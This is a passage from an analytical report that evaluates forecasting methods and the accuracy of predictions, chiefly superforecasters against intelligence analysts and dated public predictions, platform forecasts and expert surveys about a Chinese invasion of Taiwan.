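4. Convert back to a probability: 1 / (1 + e^−1.759) = 0.853, or about 85%.

Without the third step, 0.880 converts back to about 71%, close to the ordinary average of 70%.

When three people say 60%, 70% and 80%, the right combined forecast can be 85%, because each may know something the others don't. Suppose all three began at 50% and each then found a separate, independent piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, someone who knew all three pieces should add the log-odds, which gives 2.639, or 93%. This is the same as multiplying the average log-odds by 3. If all three had instead read the same article, there would be only one piece of evidence, and the factor should be 1. A factor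 of 2, which gives 85%, suits people who share some of what they know. The project estimated its factor from data.

Extremizing a forecast from 71% to 85% improves its score on the ordinary Brier scale from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.50 to 0.73 if it doesn't. It therefore improves the average score only if events of this kind happen more than about 78% of the time.

Extremizing can go badly wrong for rare events, because it pushes forecasts away from 50% and ignores the base rate. Suppose the base rate of a disaster is 1%, and three analysts each find separate evidence that raises their own estimate to 5%. Extremizing their forecasts with a factor of 2 gives 0.3%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 5.2, so someone with all three pieces would multiply the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 5.2 three times and arrive at about 59%. Real analysts share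 most of their evidence, so 59% is far too high for any realistic case, but the combined estimate should still rise above 5% if they hold any separate evidence. A planner who gets a very low probability of war from a forecasting platform has reason to ask whether the platform extremized it.

### What Goldstein and colleagues compared

The intelligence agencies had their own forecasting system, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010 on a classified network. Analysts traded on it for points instead of money. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives its history. Friedman also wrote the survey of security officials. By the time its funding ran out in 2020, the market had drawn about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, or about 44 each. A market with so little trading can be slow to reflect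 news because its prices change only when somebody trades.

Seth Goldstein, the IARPA manager in charge of ACE, and three colleagues compared this market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions that ran between August 2013 and May 2014. They never published their paper, but *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, reports its results. The analysts' market had an average daily Brier score of 0.23, and the project's best method had 0.15.

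The gap of about 35% is between the scores, and it doesn't mean the project was right 35% more often. If the scores are on the tournament's scale of 0 to 2, a forecaster who is always 87% sure and right 87% of the time would score 0.23, while one who is always 92% sure and right 92% of the time would score 0.15.

The best method was a version of the formula above. It took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers on the project's prediction polls, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and test results, and extremized the total. Goldstein and colleagues picked it after seeing how the methods had done. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, because one of many methods may come first by luck. They replied that several other methods were within 2% of it, which suggests that the late choice explains very little of the gap.

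The bigger problem is that this formula was applied only to the volunteers' forecasts, not to the analysts'. The paper also contains two simpler comparisons. Some of the project's volunteers traded on a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article by Arb's founders for an American think tank, reports a 10% edge for the volunteers in this comparison, which was not statistically significant. The simple average of the volunteers' poll forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market.

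A randomised experiment within the tournament produced much the same order. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that the project assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts, but less accurate than team polls once the researchers combined the forecasts with a statistical formula. Because assignment was random, the difference came from the method. Most of the 35% difference probably did too. Testing this would require collecting poll forecasts from analysts and combining them with the same formula, and Arb knew of no such test.

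The groups also differed in other ways. The volunteers got a small payment, and the analysts may have trusted some information too much because it was secret. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, raised this possible bias in reply to Arb. He also doubted that the market measured expert opinion at all. Analysts specialise, but on the market an expert on the Horn of Africa could trade on the price of the rouble, perhaps as a break from work. One official told Samotin and colleagues that many analysts took part because they enjoyed it.

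The scoring may also have slightly favoured the polls. Each question's score was an average over the days it was open, and every question counted equally. A question such as "Will X happen by June?" closes early if X happens, so the few forecasts made by then carry a lot of weight. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by giving a somewhat higher probability than they believe. The poll forecasters had this incentive because the project scored them this way, whereas traders on both markets worked under a different rule.

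Even in the fairer comparison, forecasters without security clearances did about as well as analysts who had them.

### Where the 30 percent came from

Ignatius can't have been using Goldstein's finished results, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, point this out in a reply to the debate that Arb's review started. They suggest that Ignatius might have seen figures from the previous year, but say they don't know. Ruhl says somebody leaked early results from the programme.

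Mellers and others in a 2017 article, and Good Judgment on its website, later cited Goldstein's paper for the claim that *superforecasters* had beaten the analysts by 30%. The paper can't support that claim, because the winning method drew on both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and the paper contains no separate result for superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed this to Arb in March 2022, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler write that the company has corrected its website.

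They also argue indirectly that a superforecaster market would probably have beaten the analysts' market. The winning formula beat the analysts' market by 34.7% in the tournament's third year. In the fourth year, the project gave superforecasters their own market, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from the formula's. The argument is reasonable but limited, because it combines results from different years and different sets of questions, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that there was none.

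Tetlock's wording, which Kokotajlo quotes, is more careful than the newspaper's. Tetlock says the project beat the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent", about the same margin by which superforecasters were beating the project's own market. If both margins are right, the two markets must have been about equally accurate, which agrees with Goldstein's data.

### Written intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies mainly produce written reports, and a prediction market is only a sideline. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the analysts' market with such reports, and Samotin and colleagues cite it as showing that the market was more accurate. If so, the project's lead over ordinary intelligence work would be larger than its lead over the market.

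But reports say "likely" instead of 70%, so Stastny and Lehner had readers estimate what probability each report implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objects that the market's traders were a small, self-selected part of the analytic workforce, who probably liked numbers and may have been better at forecasting than their colleagues. Mandel also found, as Arb notes, that the readers' average scores for the reports ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 and matched the scores for the readers' own opinions almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). The study seems to have measured the readers at least as much as the reports. The Canadian analysts in the previous section, who put numbers in their reports, are a better guide to what finished analysis can achieve.

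The agencies made almost no use of either system. One official estimated that 10 to 20 finished reports cited the market over its lifetime, and none of the 25 officials and analysts whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put prediction polls into reports. When asked about the obstacles, 60% gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, 56% to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities and 48% to ignorance of how accurate the systems were. So the fact that governments ignored these forecasts is little evidence against them.

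### Forecasters against experts

Goldstein's paper was supposed to be the best evidence that generalist forecasters beat specialists. Arb looked for more evidence. It was 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models, but it found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts. In most of those, either the experts had aims other than accuracy or there were too few of them to make a good average.

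The only study Arb found that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts was an unpublished extension of work on infectious disease. IFP reports that across 217 questions, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average of the experts, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. The experts had all chosen to take part in a forecasting exercise, so they may have been better forecasters than most of their profession, and the true gap could be wider.

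Arb's founders still think the very best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probability, but this is their judgement of scattered evidence, not a measurement. One founder, Misha Yagudin, helps lead a team of competitive forecasters, so he had little to gain from finding the advantage so small.

Warren Hatch of Good Judgment answered that most of the studies in the review didn't include superforecasters, so they couldn't settle much about how good superforecasters are. He also rejected the idea of a contest, saying the best results come from having both superforecasters and experts, as much as possible. He is probably right, since the people who did best in the disease study were both superforecasters and experts, though his position is also convenient for a company that sells superforecasts and can't point to a direct win over experts.

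There is also a practical argument for combining them. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story on the British government's response to COVID-19. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, had said that some of the most useful material he received was explanations of what was going on, rather than forecasts. Similarly, a company worried about chip supply needs both a probability that Washington will tighten a rule and somebody who can explain which of its suppliers the rule would affect.

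The case for selecting forecasters by their record has held up better than the case against experts. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that superforecasters keep their advantage in both markets and polls, and advises managers to use small, select crowds. The paper compares forecasters only with other forecasters. RAND compared specialists with a crowd on a subject close to AI, how fast China would learn to make advanced chips, and this report covers that comparison later with the predictions about Chinese chipmaking.

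## Public predictions that China would invade Taiwan

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that China had ambitions to take Taiwan. He called the threat "manifest during this decade, in fact in the next six years", as USNI News (2021) reported. Those six years end in March 2027, and people now call them the Davidson window.

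Davidson didn't say what the threat would lead to, and reporters interpreted him differently. The Taipei Times (2021) reported him as saying that China could invade within six years. USNI News wrote that China could attempt to take control of Taiwan by the end of the decade. According to a CNN report that ABC 17 News carried in March 2026, he had said that China wanted to be *ready* to invade. Each version would need its own resolution criteria. If March 2027 passes without an invasion, critics can call Davidson wrong, and he can answer that the threat was manifest all along.

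### Dated predictions of war

Other officials and scholars soon gave their own dates. The table lists the best-known ones from von Sydow's review, plus a later one from the chip analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, who wrote in *The Chip Insider®–One-China* (February 2026) that he had predicted the conflict would start in 2027.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adm. Philip Davidson | March 2021 | The threat is "manifest" in the next six years | Unscorable |
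| Robert O'Brien, former US national security adviser | 2021 | An invasion could come within two years | Expired, but said only "could" |
| Oriana Skylar Mastro, US scholar | 2022 | "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years | Open until 2027 |
| Adm. Mike Gilday, head of the US Navy | October 2022 | The window for an invasion could come as early as 2022 or 2023 | Unscorable |
| Gen. Mike Minihan, US Air Force | Early 2023 | A "gut" feeling that the US would be at war with China in 2025 | Expired and wrong |
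| Matt Pottinger, former US deputy national security adviser | April 2023 | "More than 50 per cent chance" of an invasion within ten years | Open until April 2033 |
| Robert O'Brien | May 2023 | An invasion could come within two years | Expired, but said only "could" |
| G. Dan Hutcheson | February 2026 | The conflict will start in 2027 | Open until the end of 2027 |

Von Sydow traces Mastro's statement to a Stanford podcast, Gilday's to Defense News, Minihan's to a Guardian report on a leaked memo, Pottinger's to Business Insider, and O'Brien's second warning to Asia News Network.

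Minihan's prediction is the only clear miss. He gave a gut feeling rather than a probability, so his Brier score depends on what probability we assign to it. Any probability from 51% to 100% would score between 0.26 and 1.

O'Brien's two deadlines have also passed, but "could" applies even to an event with a 5% chance, so the lack of an invasion doesn't refute him. His record still gives some reason for doubt, because he put the danger two years away in both 2021 and 2023. Gilday named the earliest date when the danger might begin but no date when it would end. Von Sydow paraphrases both men, whose own words may have been firmer.

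Mastro gave the highest probability, but for the most vaguely defined event. A 100% forecast scores 1 if China uses no force by the deadline, but it would score 0 if China fired a warning shot at a Taiwanese patrol boat and that counted as "some sort of use of force". Only Pottinger gave an event, a probability and a deadline, though his "more than 50 per cent" could mean anything from just over 50% to 100%.

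Newer warnings are no easier to score. *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026) cites an Axios report that some advisers to President Trump feared a Chinese move within five years. One adviser saw a "much higher likelihood" that Taiwan could be "on the table" in that period and warned that the American chip supply chain would not be ready. Nobody will be able to say in 2031 whether the adviser was right about the likelihood. The supply chain warning is more useful because a company can check its own suppliers now.

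### Readiness for war and plans for one

In October 2021 Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, estimated that China would be capable of a full-scale invasion by 2025. He was not predicting war, though people often list his estimate among the failed predictions of one. Only an attempted invasion could show for certain whether he was right about China's capability. The next best evidence is a later judgement by someone with good information. In 2026 a US official said there were "way too many pieces that aren't quite in place yet", according to The Straits Times. That suggests Chiu's date was too early, at least if capability means being able to win.

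The 2027 date also began as a claim about China's readiness. In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that President Xi Jinping had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, the centenary of their founding. The Pentagon said in late 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times (2026). Neither statement was a prediction that China would attack. General Ronald Clark, who was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare his testimony, now commands the US Army in the Pacific. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that Clark said in October 2026 that his command treats 2027 as a deadline for its own preparations, not as a forecast.

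The US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, concluded that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timeline for unification. It also found that Chinese officials knew a landing would carry "a high risk of failure". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that the assessment contradicts a widespread interpretation of what Burns said. It doesn't contradict Burns himself, since an army can be ready to invade even if its leaders have set no date for an invasion.

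The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts considered the agencies' assessment faulty. But by October, US officials had become more confident that no invasion would come before 2028. According to the Straits Times, the main reasons were that Xi's anti-corruption campaign had set back the armed forces and that Beijing wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would produce a friendlier government. The officials expect the danger to grow if the ruling party wins a fourth term in a row, and one thought 2028 would become risky.

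The first reason is weaker than it looks. The purge has left only two active members on the Central Military Commission, which runs China's armed forces and used to have seven. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) considers an attack unlikely in such circumstances, but it also suggests that Xi may have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an immediate attack infeasible and preferred to be ready by 2035. If so, the purge disrupts the army now but also removes a general who was restraining Xi.

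### Commentators who expected no war

Listing only the alarming predictions would understate commentators' accuracy, because many doubted that war was coming and have so far been right. In 2021 the China scholar Linda Jakobson called military conflict "highly unlikely", according to von Sydow. In 2013 Richard Bush, another specialist, considered the use of force the least likely of the bad outcomes over the next few years. Yi Chen wrote in 2019 that unification could not happen for 20 to 30 years.

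Ely Ratner, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for the region, said in November 2025, "absolutely I think we can get to the end of this decade" without major Chinese aggression against Taiwan. President Trump said the same week that "China doesn't want to do that". Improve the News quotes both men in *Will China Invade Taiwan by 2030?*, a collection of claims on either side. Trump also said in 2025 that Xi had told him China would not invade while Trump was in office, a claim that runs until January 2029. In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (October 2026), Ningrong Liu called the 2027 countdown a mirage that causes unnecessary panic.

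The doubters were no more precise than the alarmists. Jakobson's "highly unlikely" has no time frame. Ratner said that the world *can* get to 2030 without aggression, which a war would not disprove, and O'Brien's "could" is similarly compatible with either outcome. Optimists also sometimes went too far. To-Hai Liou wrote in 2013 of hopes that Xi and Ma Ying-jeou, then Taiwan's president, might win the Nobel Peace Prize.

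### Forecasts for the same periods

In mid-2021, a few months after Davidson's testimony, six anonymous superforecasters estimated the chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people before 2026. Chivers (2021) describes their method.

The forecasters began with the base rate. One wrote that the chance of an attack in the next five years had to be below 50%. If every five-year period had carried a 50% chance, the probability of 70 years without an invasion would have been 0.5¹⁴, or about one in 16,000. They then raised their estimates because of China's growing strength, its more aggressive language and Taiwan's poor defences. They lowered them because a failed war would be a huge risk for any Chinese leader and because China could wait. Their final estimates ranged from 8% to 23%, with a median of 14%.

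They also gave a median 83% chance that the United States would defend Taiwan against an invasion. Multiplying the two medians gives a roughly 12% chance of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan by the end of 2025. Minihan expected a similar event.

Metaculus forecasters began estimating the chance of a full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan in May 2022, and their typical forecast of an invasion before 2025 was about 6%. They count it as an invasion if China deploys at least 1,000 troops to Taiwan to bring the main island under its rule, according to a comment on *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The 6% figure comes from the crowd's "baseline score" of 90.6 on the part of the Metaculus question that closed at the start of 2025. Metaculus calculates this score as 100 × (1 + log₂ P), where P is the probability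 the crowd gave to what actually happened, and averages it over the life of the question. A score of 90.6 corresponds to a 94% probability of no invasion.

The next table compares these forecasts with later ones. The Polymarket prices come from The Sharp Take (2026), a website that recorded them in late April 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, mid-2021 | Conflict with 100 or more deaths before 2026 | 14% | 0.0196 |
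| Metaculus, average from May 2022 | Invasion before 2025 | About 6% | About 0.004 |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion in 2025 | 0.1% | 0.000001 |
| RAND, November 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack by 25 May 2026 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Polymarket, April 2026 | Invasion by 30 June 2026 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Polymarket, April 2026 | Invasion by 30 September 2026 | 7% | 0.0049 |
| Polymarket, April 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2026 | 7.5% | Open |
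| Metaculus, November 2025 | Invasion before 2028 | 10% | Open |
| Metaculus, first half of 2025 | Invasion before 2030 | 25% to 30% | Open |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Invasion before 2030 | 32% | Open |
| Sentinel, 2025 | Attempted invasion by 2030 | 43% | Open |
| Metaculus, first half of 2025 | Invasion before 2035 | 35% to 41% | Open |

The tiny score in the third row deserves little credit. *Will China invade Taiwan in 2025?* (kikollan, 2025) covered the whole year, but the 0.1% forecast dates from November, when only a few weeks remained and any preparations for a landing would have been obvious. The superforecasters' 14% forecast was much harder to make because it covered more than four years.

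Some of these forecasts are hard to reconcile. Polymarket's 7% covers about five months and only an invasion, whereas RAND's 1% covers six months and includes a blockade or any other attack. The periods overlap by only a month, but nothing in the news explains a sevenfold increase. Interest may account for part of the market price. In late April, a trader who bet against an invasion by the end of the year paid about 92.5 cents to receive a dollar eight months later. If the trader could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, the bet made sense only if the chance of an invasion was below about 5%. Prices were also falling quickly. On 11 April the same three contracts were at 4%, 7% and 9%, according to Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026).

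Sentinel, a group of forecasters who monitor global catastrophic risks, gave the highest estimate for 2030. A passage from its newsletter, which a trader posted on the Manifold page, gives a 43% chance of an attempted invasion, with a range from 20% to 70%. The width of that range shows that structured forecasts are not a single, settled opinion. Spread over about five years, 43% is roughly 11% a year. Pottinger, one of the best-known hawks, gave "more than 50 per cent" over ten years, which is about 7% a year if taken as 50%. On that reading, Sentinel's estimate of the annual risk was higher than his.

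The Metaculus crowd is also not far from Pottinger. Its highest figure for an invasion before 2035 is 41%. On the Metaculus question *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?*, as stored in June 2026, nineteen forecasters gave the same figure for the case in which China does not renounce force, the outcome nearly everyone expects. *Formosa*, by McGuire and Ottinger, cites about 800 forecasters who put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%. McGuire, who ranks highly on Metaculus, thinks that is a little high and puts the chance at 25%.

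Commentators and forecasters therefore disagree much more about the next year or two than about the next ten. Someone ordering chips for delivery in 2027 has good reason to ignore a general's gut feeling, but Pottinger and the crowd give similar cause for concern to a company deciding where to build a factory that will run until 2040.

Forecasters' public revisions also show how they treat new evidence. In the first half of 2025, the casens series gave a 5% chance of an invasion before 2026 and a 20% chance of one before 2028. By November, those figures had fallen to 0.4% and 10%. The passage of time alone would have lowered the 20% only to about 16%. The forecasters must have had other reasons to lower it further, and they did so some months before the US intelligence agencies published their assessment.

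### Why years of peace prove so little

Suppose a commentator gives a 50% chance of war by some date, a forecaster gives 2%, and no war comes. The commentator's Brier score is 0.25 and the forecaster's is 0.0004. The commentator's score is 625 times the forecaster's, but that doesn't by itself show that the forecaster understands China far better.

But a single period of peace is weak evidence about who was right. It had a 98% chance on the forecaster's view and a 50% chance on the commentator's, so it favours the forecaster by only about two to one. A planner who had thought both equally likely to be right should now put about 66% on the forecaster. One who had thought the commentator four times as likely to be right should still think the commentator about twice as likely.

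The two calculations differ because the Brier score measures how far each forecast was from the outcome, while the ratio compares how surprising the outcome was under each forecast. Peace would not have been very surprising even to someone who put the chance of war at 50%. If war had broken out, the ratio would have favoured the commentator by 25 to one.

For the same reason, the lack of an invasion so far is only weak evidence against Pottinger's prediction. If the risk of invasion was 7% a year, there was a 78% chance that China would not invade between April 2023 and December 2026. A sceptic who gave 10% over the whole ten years would have put that chance at 96%. The lack of an invasion therefore favours the sceptic by only about 1.24 to one, and by even less if most of the danger comes after Taiwan's 2028 election.

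More outcomes would help if they were independent. If one forecaster gave a 50% chance to each of five unrelated events, another gave 2%, and none of the events happened, the results would favour the second forecaster by about 29 to one. The six scored rows in the table overlap so heavily that they amount to little more than one observation: China did not attack Taiwan between 2021 and the autumn of 2026.

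Someone who knew nothing about China and answered 0% to every question in the table would have beaten the superforecasters, Metaculus, RAND and Polymarket on all six scored rows. The good record of those who called war unlikely is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill.

Even after a war, the Brier score might not distinguish a forecaster who always said 0% from a more careful one. Suppose someone said 0% every year from 1950 to 2025 and again in a 77th year, when China invaded. One total miss in 77 years gives an average score of 1/77, or 0.0130. Someone who gave the historical base rate of 1.3% every year would average 0.0128, which is practically the same. On the logarithmic scores that Metaculus uses, the first forecaster would do infinitely badly, because they gave a 0% chance to something that happened.

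A third forecaster, who said 1.3% in the quiet years but 40% in the year of the invasion, would average 0.0048. A planner would want to find this forecaster, but couldn't do so from the quiet years, because until the 77th year the record would be identical to that of the forecaster who always says 1.3%. Evidence about who can tell when a war is approaching has to come from places where wars have happened.

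### Warnings meant to prevent a war

Defenders of the alarming predictions object to this scoring because Davidson was a commander asking for resources. He wanted $4.68 billion for deterrence in the Pacific in the 2022 budget year, and his command projected a need for another $22.69 billion over the following five years. They argue that if his testimony helped get stronger forces into the region, and those forces led Beijing to wait, then the lack of a war is his success. Beijing called the testimony "hype" meant to inflate American defence spending. On either view, Davidson was making a case for action, and a low score would not reflect the purpose of his testimony.

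One of the argument's two premises is that the warnings changed what people did, and the evidence for this is good. Clark says that the US Army has since made plans to be ready, and under one programme it has positioned troops, equipment and supplies in the region. ABC 17 News reports that the Davidson window added urgency to Taiwan's military reform, and The Straits Times reports that the 2027 date added urgency for several US administrations.

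There is little evidence that these preparations stopped an invasion that China would otherwise have launched. Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, writes that Beijing has not tried to invade "both because it could not and because it did not want to". His second reason does not depend on American warnings, and neither do the officials' two reasons for expecting peace until 2028, the purge and the Taiwanese election. Deterrence probably still plays some part, since the intelligence agencies think that Beijing will almost certainly weigh whether the United States would intervene.

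Speakers can use this argument to excuse any outcome, by saying their warning was right if war comes and that it worked if war doesn't. Experts in Tetlock's research used a similar defence when they called a failed prediction the right mistake to make. A speaker could make the claim testable by giving two probabilities in advance, one for an invasion if a named measure goes ahead and one for an invasion if it doesn't.

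Metaculus already has conditional questions like this. In the one on renouncing force, forecasters put the chance of an invasion at 41% if China does not renounce force and 10% if it does. The gap doesn't show that renouncing force would prevent an invasion, because a China that renounced force would probably have lost interest in invading already. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because only one of the conditions will come true. It would take many such pairs, on many disputes, to learn whether a forecaster's conditional estimates are accurate.

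Someone who believes that deterrence is holding China back should become less worried as forces arrive and more worried when they are delayed, so a quicker check is to see whether their estimates change in this way. O'Brien's two-year warning didn't change between 2021 and 2023, although he may have thought that China was preparing faster. Events in 2026 provide a better test. After visiting Beijing in May, Trump held off on approving about $14 billion of arms for Taiwan and called the package a "negotiating chip". If American arms were the main thing preventing a war in the near future, the danger should have grown, but US officials came to see an invasion before 2028 as less likely. Other things changed in those months, so this is only modest evidence against the strong form of the argument. The best evidence would be Chinese records showing that leaders had considered an attack and dropped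 the idea because of a particular American or Taiwanese measure, but those records may stay closed for decades.

Even if a warning helps deter an invasion, that doesn't make it a good forecast. A planner who wants to know whether Taiwanese chips will keep arriving needs the probability of war after everyone has reacted to the warnings. The superforecasters were trying to estimate that probability for an invasion by 2026. A commander who describes what will happen if nobody acts is answering a different question, and may answer it well. McGuire and Ottinger address the two questions separately. They give McGuire's estimate of a 25% chance of an invasion within ten years, then argue that Taiwan could reduce the danger by buying cheap weapons such as sea mines and small drones.

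## What surveyed China specialists expected over Taiwan

Only a handful of officials and scholars gave dates for a war over Taiwan, and they became well known partly because their predictions were alarming. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers surveyed the wider field several times. Most specialists did not think an invasion was likely, although about half of those in one large survey expected China to use force in some lesser way. Researchers asked for a probability in few of the surveys, so the specialists' accuracy is hard to judge.

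### "Possible", "unlikely" and "likely"

In August and September 2022, soon after China held unprecedented military exercises around Taiwan, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, polled 64 specialists. They included 28 former senior US officials and 23 former government analysts. 63% called an amphibious invasion within ten years "possible", 27% "unlikely" and 8% "likely". The breakdown by profession implies that one more person chose "very likely", so about 9% considered an invasion at least likely.

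None of the 28 former senior officials surveyed called an invasion likely, though several of the loudest public warnings came from people with similar careers. About 83% of all the specialists thought China had no plan to use significant force by 2027. But more than three quarters said China would invade within six months if Taiwan declared independence.

Both "Most experts say China could invade Taiwan" and "Fewer than one in ten experts think an invasion likely" would be accurate headlines for these results. The first gives readers almost no information, because almost anyone could have answered "possible", whether they put the chance of an invasion at 2% or 60%.

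A later survey did not offer "possible" as an answer. Kavanagh (2025), in *Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?*, reports that the think tank Defense Priorities emailed 162 US-based specialists in January 2025 and got 51 replies. Respondents rated an invasion within five years as very likely, somewhat likely, somewhat unlikely or very unlikely. About 85% chose one of the two "unlikely" answers, and nobody chose "very likely". The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because this one asked a different group about a period half as long as in the CSIS survey. But the result suggests that many people who answer "possible" would answer "unlikely" if they had to choose between likely and unlikely.

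Defense Priorities favours a more restrained US foreign policy, and Kavanagh uses the result to question whether Taiwan should be so central to US policy. More than two thirds of the people on the mailing list didn't reply, and those who did may have been unusually sympathetic to the think tank's views. But CSIS also found that very few specialists thought an invasion was likely.

Strategists in general were far more alarmed. International Business Times' *China will forcibly retake Taiwan within next decade* reported that 70% of respondents to an Atlantic Council poll published in early 2023 agreed that China would try to retake Taiwan by force within ten years. Knowledge of China may explain some of the gap between 70% and 9%, but the question format probably explains a lot of it too. Respondents were reacting to a statement that China would use force, and Friedman's experiment with security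 officials showed that people tend to overrate the likelihood of whatever statement they are given. "By force" could also include a blockade.

The surveys of specialists share respondents, so they are not independent. CSIS named 47 American participants in its late 2023 survey, and it had also named 31 of them in its 2022 survey. Bonny Lin, the lead author of both surveys, answered both, as did Oriana Skylar Mastro, who gave a "100% chance" of some use of force within five years.

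### What the words could mean

Brier scores are calculated from numerical probabilities, but these surveys used words such as "unlikely" without tying them to a numerical scale. US intelligence agencies have a standard scale in which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. If the event doesn't happen, a respondent who meant 5% by "unlikely" scores 0.0025 and one who meant 45% scores 0.2025, which is 81 times as bad.

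The same looseness makes it hard to tell whether the specialists disagreed with other forecasters. While Defense Priorities was collecting its answers, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25% to 30%, which is "unlikely" on the intelligence agencies' scale. Matt Pottinger's estimate was "more than 50 per cent" over ten years. If that is taken as 50%, it comes to about 29% over five years, which is also "unlikely", so he could have given the same answer as most of the specialists without changing his view.

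The share of specialists who call an event likely does not measure how likely it is. If a hundred specialists each put the chance of a blockade at 55%, a newspaper could report that 100% of experts expected one. If each put it at 45%, the newspaper could report that no expert expected one, even though the group's estimate would be only ten percentage points lower.

Rankings of risks have a similar weakness, because they don't give a planner a probability. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, which helped pay for a Council on Foreign Relations survey of dangers in 2023, put growing Chinese pressure on Taiwan first in its list of the most serious ones. But the experts had rated each danger by its effect on US interests as well as its likelihood, so a high rank can reflect the damage an event would do. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, surveyed dozens of senior experts about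 threats to China in 2026 and also ranked the Taiwan Strait first.

Other recent surveys are just as hard to use. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* covers US–China relations as of December 2025. Almost half of its American specialists thought China saw the United States as an "adversary", which is a view of the relationship but not a forecast. In February 2026 the Atlantic Council published a survey of hundreds of people. The Star's *China could overtake the US economically* (2026) summarised one finding as that China "could" attempt to take Taiwan by force within a decade.

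### One question in two formats

The Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, has asked international relations scholars the same question about Taiwan several times, and their answers show how much the format matters. According to TRIP's *Faculty Surveys*, the project contacts every international relations scholar in a political science department or a school of public policy. Most of these scholars are not China specialists.

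For *TRIP Snap Poll 17 Report*, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Peterson and colleagues (2022) asked in March 2022 whether China would use military force against Taiwan's territory or armed forces within a year. TRIP asked a similar question in a survey run from 2022 to 2023, and von Sydow reports the results. For *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*, Peterson, Powers and Tierney (2025) gave about half of their respondents the yes/no version in spring 2025 and the others a slider running up to 100.

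| Survey | Format | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Yes, no or don't know | 7% yes, 71% no, 22% don't know |
| 2023 | Yes or no | 6% yes (22 of 363 people) |
| 2023 | Probability | Median of 10–19% (354 people) |
| Spring 2025 | Yes, no or don't know | 5% yes, 59% no, 36% don't know |
| Spring 2025 | Slider | Average of 30% |

In 2025, 5% of surveyed scholars expected China to use force within a year, while scholars on average put the probability at 30%. Readers would easily take both figures for the chance of an attack, although the first is a share of people and the second is an average of their estimates.

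The 30% average is probably higher than what the scholars believed. The slider group apparently had no "don't know" option, and people who don't know often choose a number near the middle. If 36% of the group had put the slider at 50, the rest would have averaged about 19%, which is at the top of the 2023 range. The same people also gave an average of 29% for a war between the United States and China over the next decade. A war is a narrower event than any Chinese use of force against Taiwan, but a 30% chance of force every year would add up to about 97% over ten years. Many of them seem to have hardly considered the length of the period.

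The 2023 answer can be scored roughly. China did not attack Taiwan in 2023 or 2024, so the median scholar's estimate of 10–19% has a Brier score between 0.01 and 0.036. The 30% average from 2025 has a score of 0.09, because China did not attack in the following year either.

Platform forecasters appear to have done better than the scholars. The Metaculus crowd's 0.1% for 2023 was almost perfect, but its question was easier because it covered only a full-scale invasion, while the scholars' question also covered a missile strike or a skirmish at sea. A fairer comparison is with the six superforecasters, who gave a 14% chance of a conflict with 100 or more deaths before 2026, or about 3% a year. The scholars' figure is three to six times as high for a broader event, though most of them probably didn't interpret it that much more broadly. However, they may have had in mind something as small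 as the two-death clash to which the Good Judgment Open crowd gave 16%.

Some people might score the outcome as a yes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taiwan* (2023) refers to Beijing's "continued military aggression" toward the island in a year when no fighting took place. CSIS later called the effects of the August 2022 and April 2023 exercises "blockade-like". Without resolution criteria, a judge might count those exercises as force against Taiwan, which would make the few scholars who answered yes right.

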